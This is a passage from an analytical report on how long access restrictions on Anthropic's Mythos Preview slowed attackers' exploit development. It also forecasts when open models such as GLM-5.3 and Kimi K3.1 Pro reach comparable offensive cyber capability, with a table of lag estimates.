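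These safeguards delay states the least, because their own teams might need only a few weeks to write a single n-day exploit without AI. The delay may be longer for a state that wants hundreds of exploits at once.

The zero-day range for states starts at zero because a state may already have had a stock of undisclosed flaws or a comparable private system. In June, the Chinese security company 360 announced that its Tulongfeng system had matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, CNA reports. A Chinese state agency could plausibly have used such a system two or three months after April. A state without a strong AI industry might have had to wait almost five months for GLM-5.3.

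Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that by mid-August, suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. This suggests that at least one state was not waiting for American access rules to change. The report does not show that the tools wrote new exploits. Booz Allen also sells cyber services to the US government, so it benefits when officials take the threat seriously.

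Each attacker goes through these n-day delays only once, not with every new patch. The table therefore describes how long the restriction on Mythos Preview protected users, but it gives little information about their safety today.

### Forecasts of wide availability

Anthropic made the clearest public forecast in April, when it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027. Adding other published measurements to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives rough forecasts.

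| Basis | When others reach Mythos Preview's level | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027, many companies | Published forecast |
| AISI's recent lag of 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026, open models | Inference |
| AISI's earlier lag of 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027, open models | Inference |
| Epoch AI's trend and open-model lag | May to June 2027, open models | Inference |

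The last row starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open models stay 6 to 7 months behind that trend, they would take 13 to 14 months to catch up with Mythos Preview. The seven-month estimate has a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so they could catch up anytime from January to December 2027.

Some companies matched Mythos Preview sooner than Anthropic expected. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 beat it on ExploitBench within three months, according to SC Media, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the same benchmark by the end of August. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that the models Anthropic had been preparing for "have now arrived". Anthropic's forecast could still prove right, because it was about many companies and runs until April 2027.

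The slower forecast may still be right about overall cyber ability. Despite its results on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 only matches the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview, on Epoch AI's index. This is why GLM-5.3 can be evidence for both an August date and one in 2027.

Experts' shorter-term judgements also went out of date quickly. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's chief technology officer, told SC Media in July that detecting flaws had never been Mythos' main strength and that no open model was close to Mythos at generating exploits. He was probably right at the time, but Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than two months later.

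A capability can spread as quickly as forecast without immediately causing the damage people feared. Lambert recalls that in April the podcast host Rob Wiblin predicted "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. By late October, Lambert thought the trouble had mostly been confined to companies that run large digital products.

The same method gives a rough estimate of how long the current restrictions might last. If open models remain four to seven months behind, one would match the publicly released GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6 Cyber between March and June. AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models can repeat the largest recent improvements, so these dates could be too early. They could also be too late for some tasks, because Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November,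 and Ament and colleagues thought it might be better than GLM-5.3 at turning fixes into exploits.
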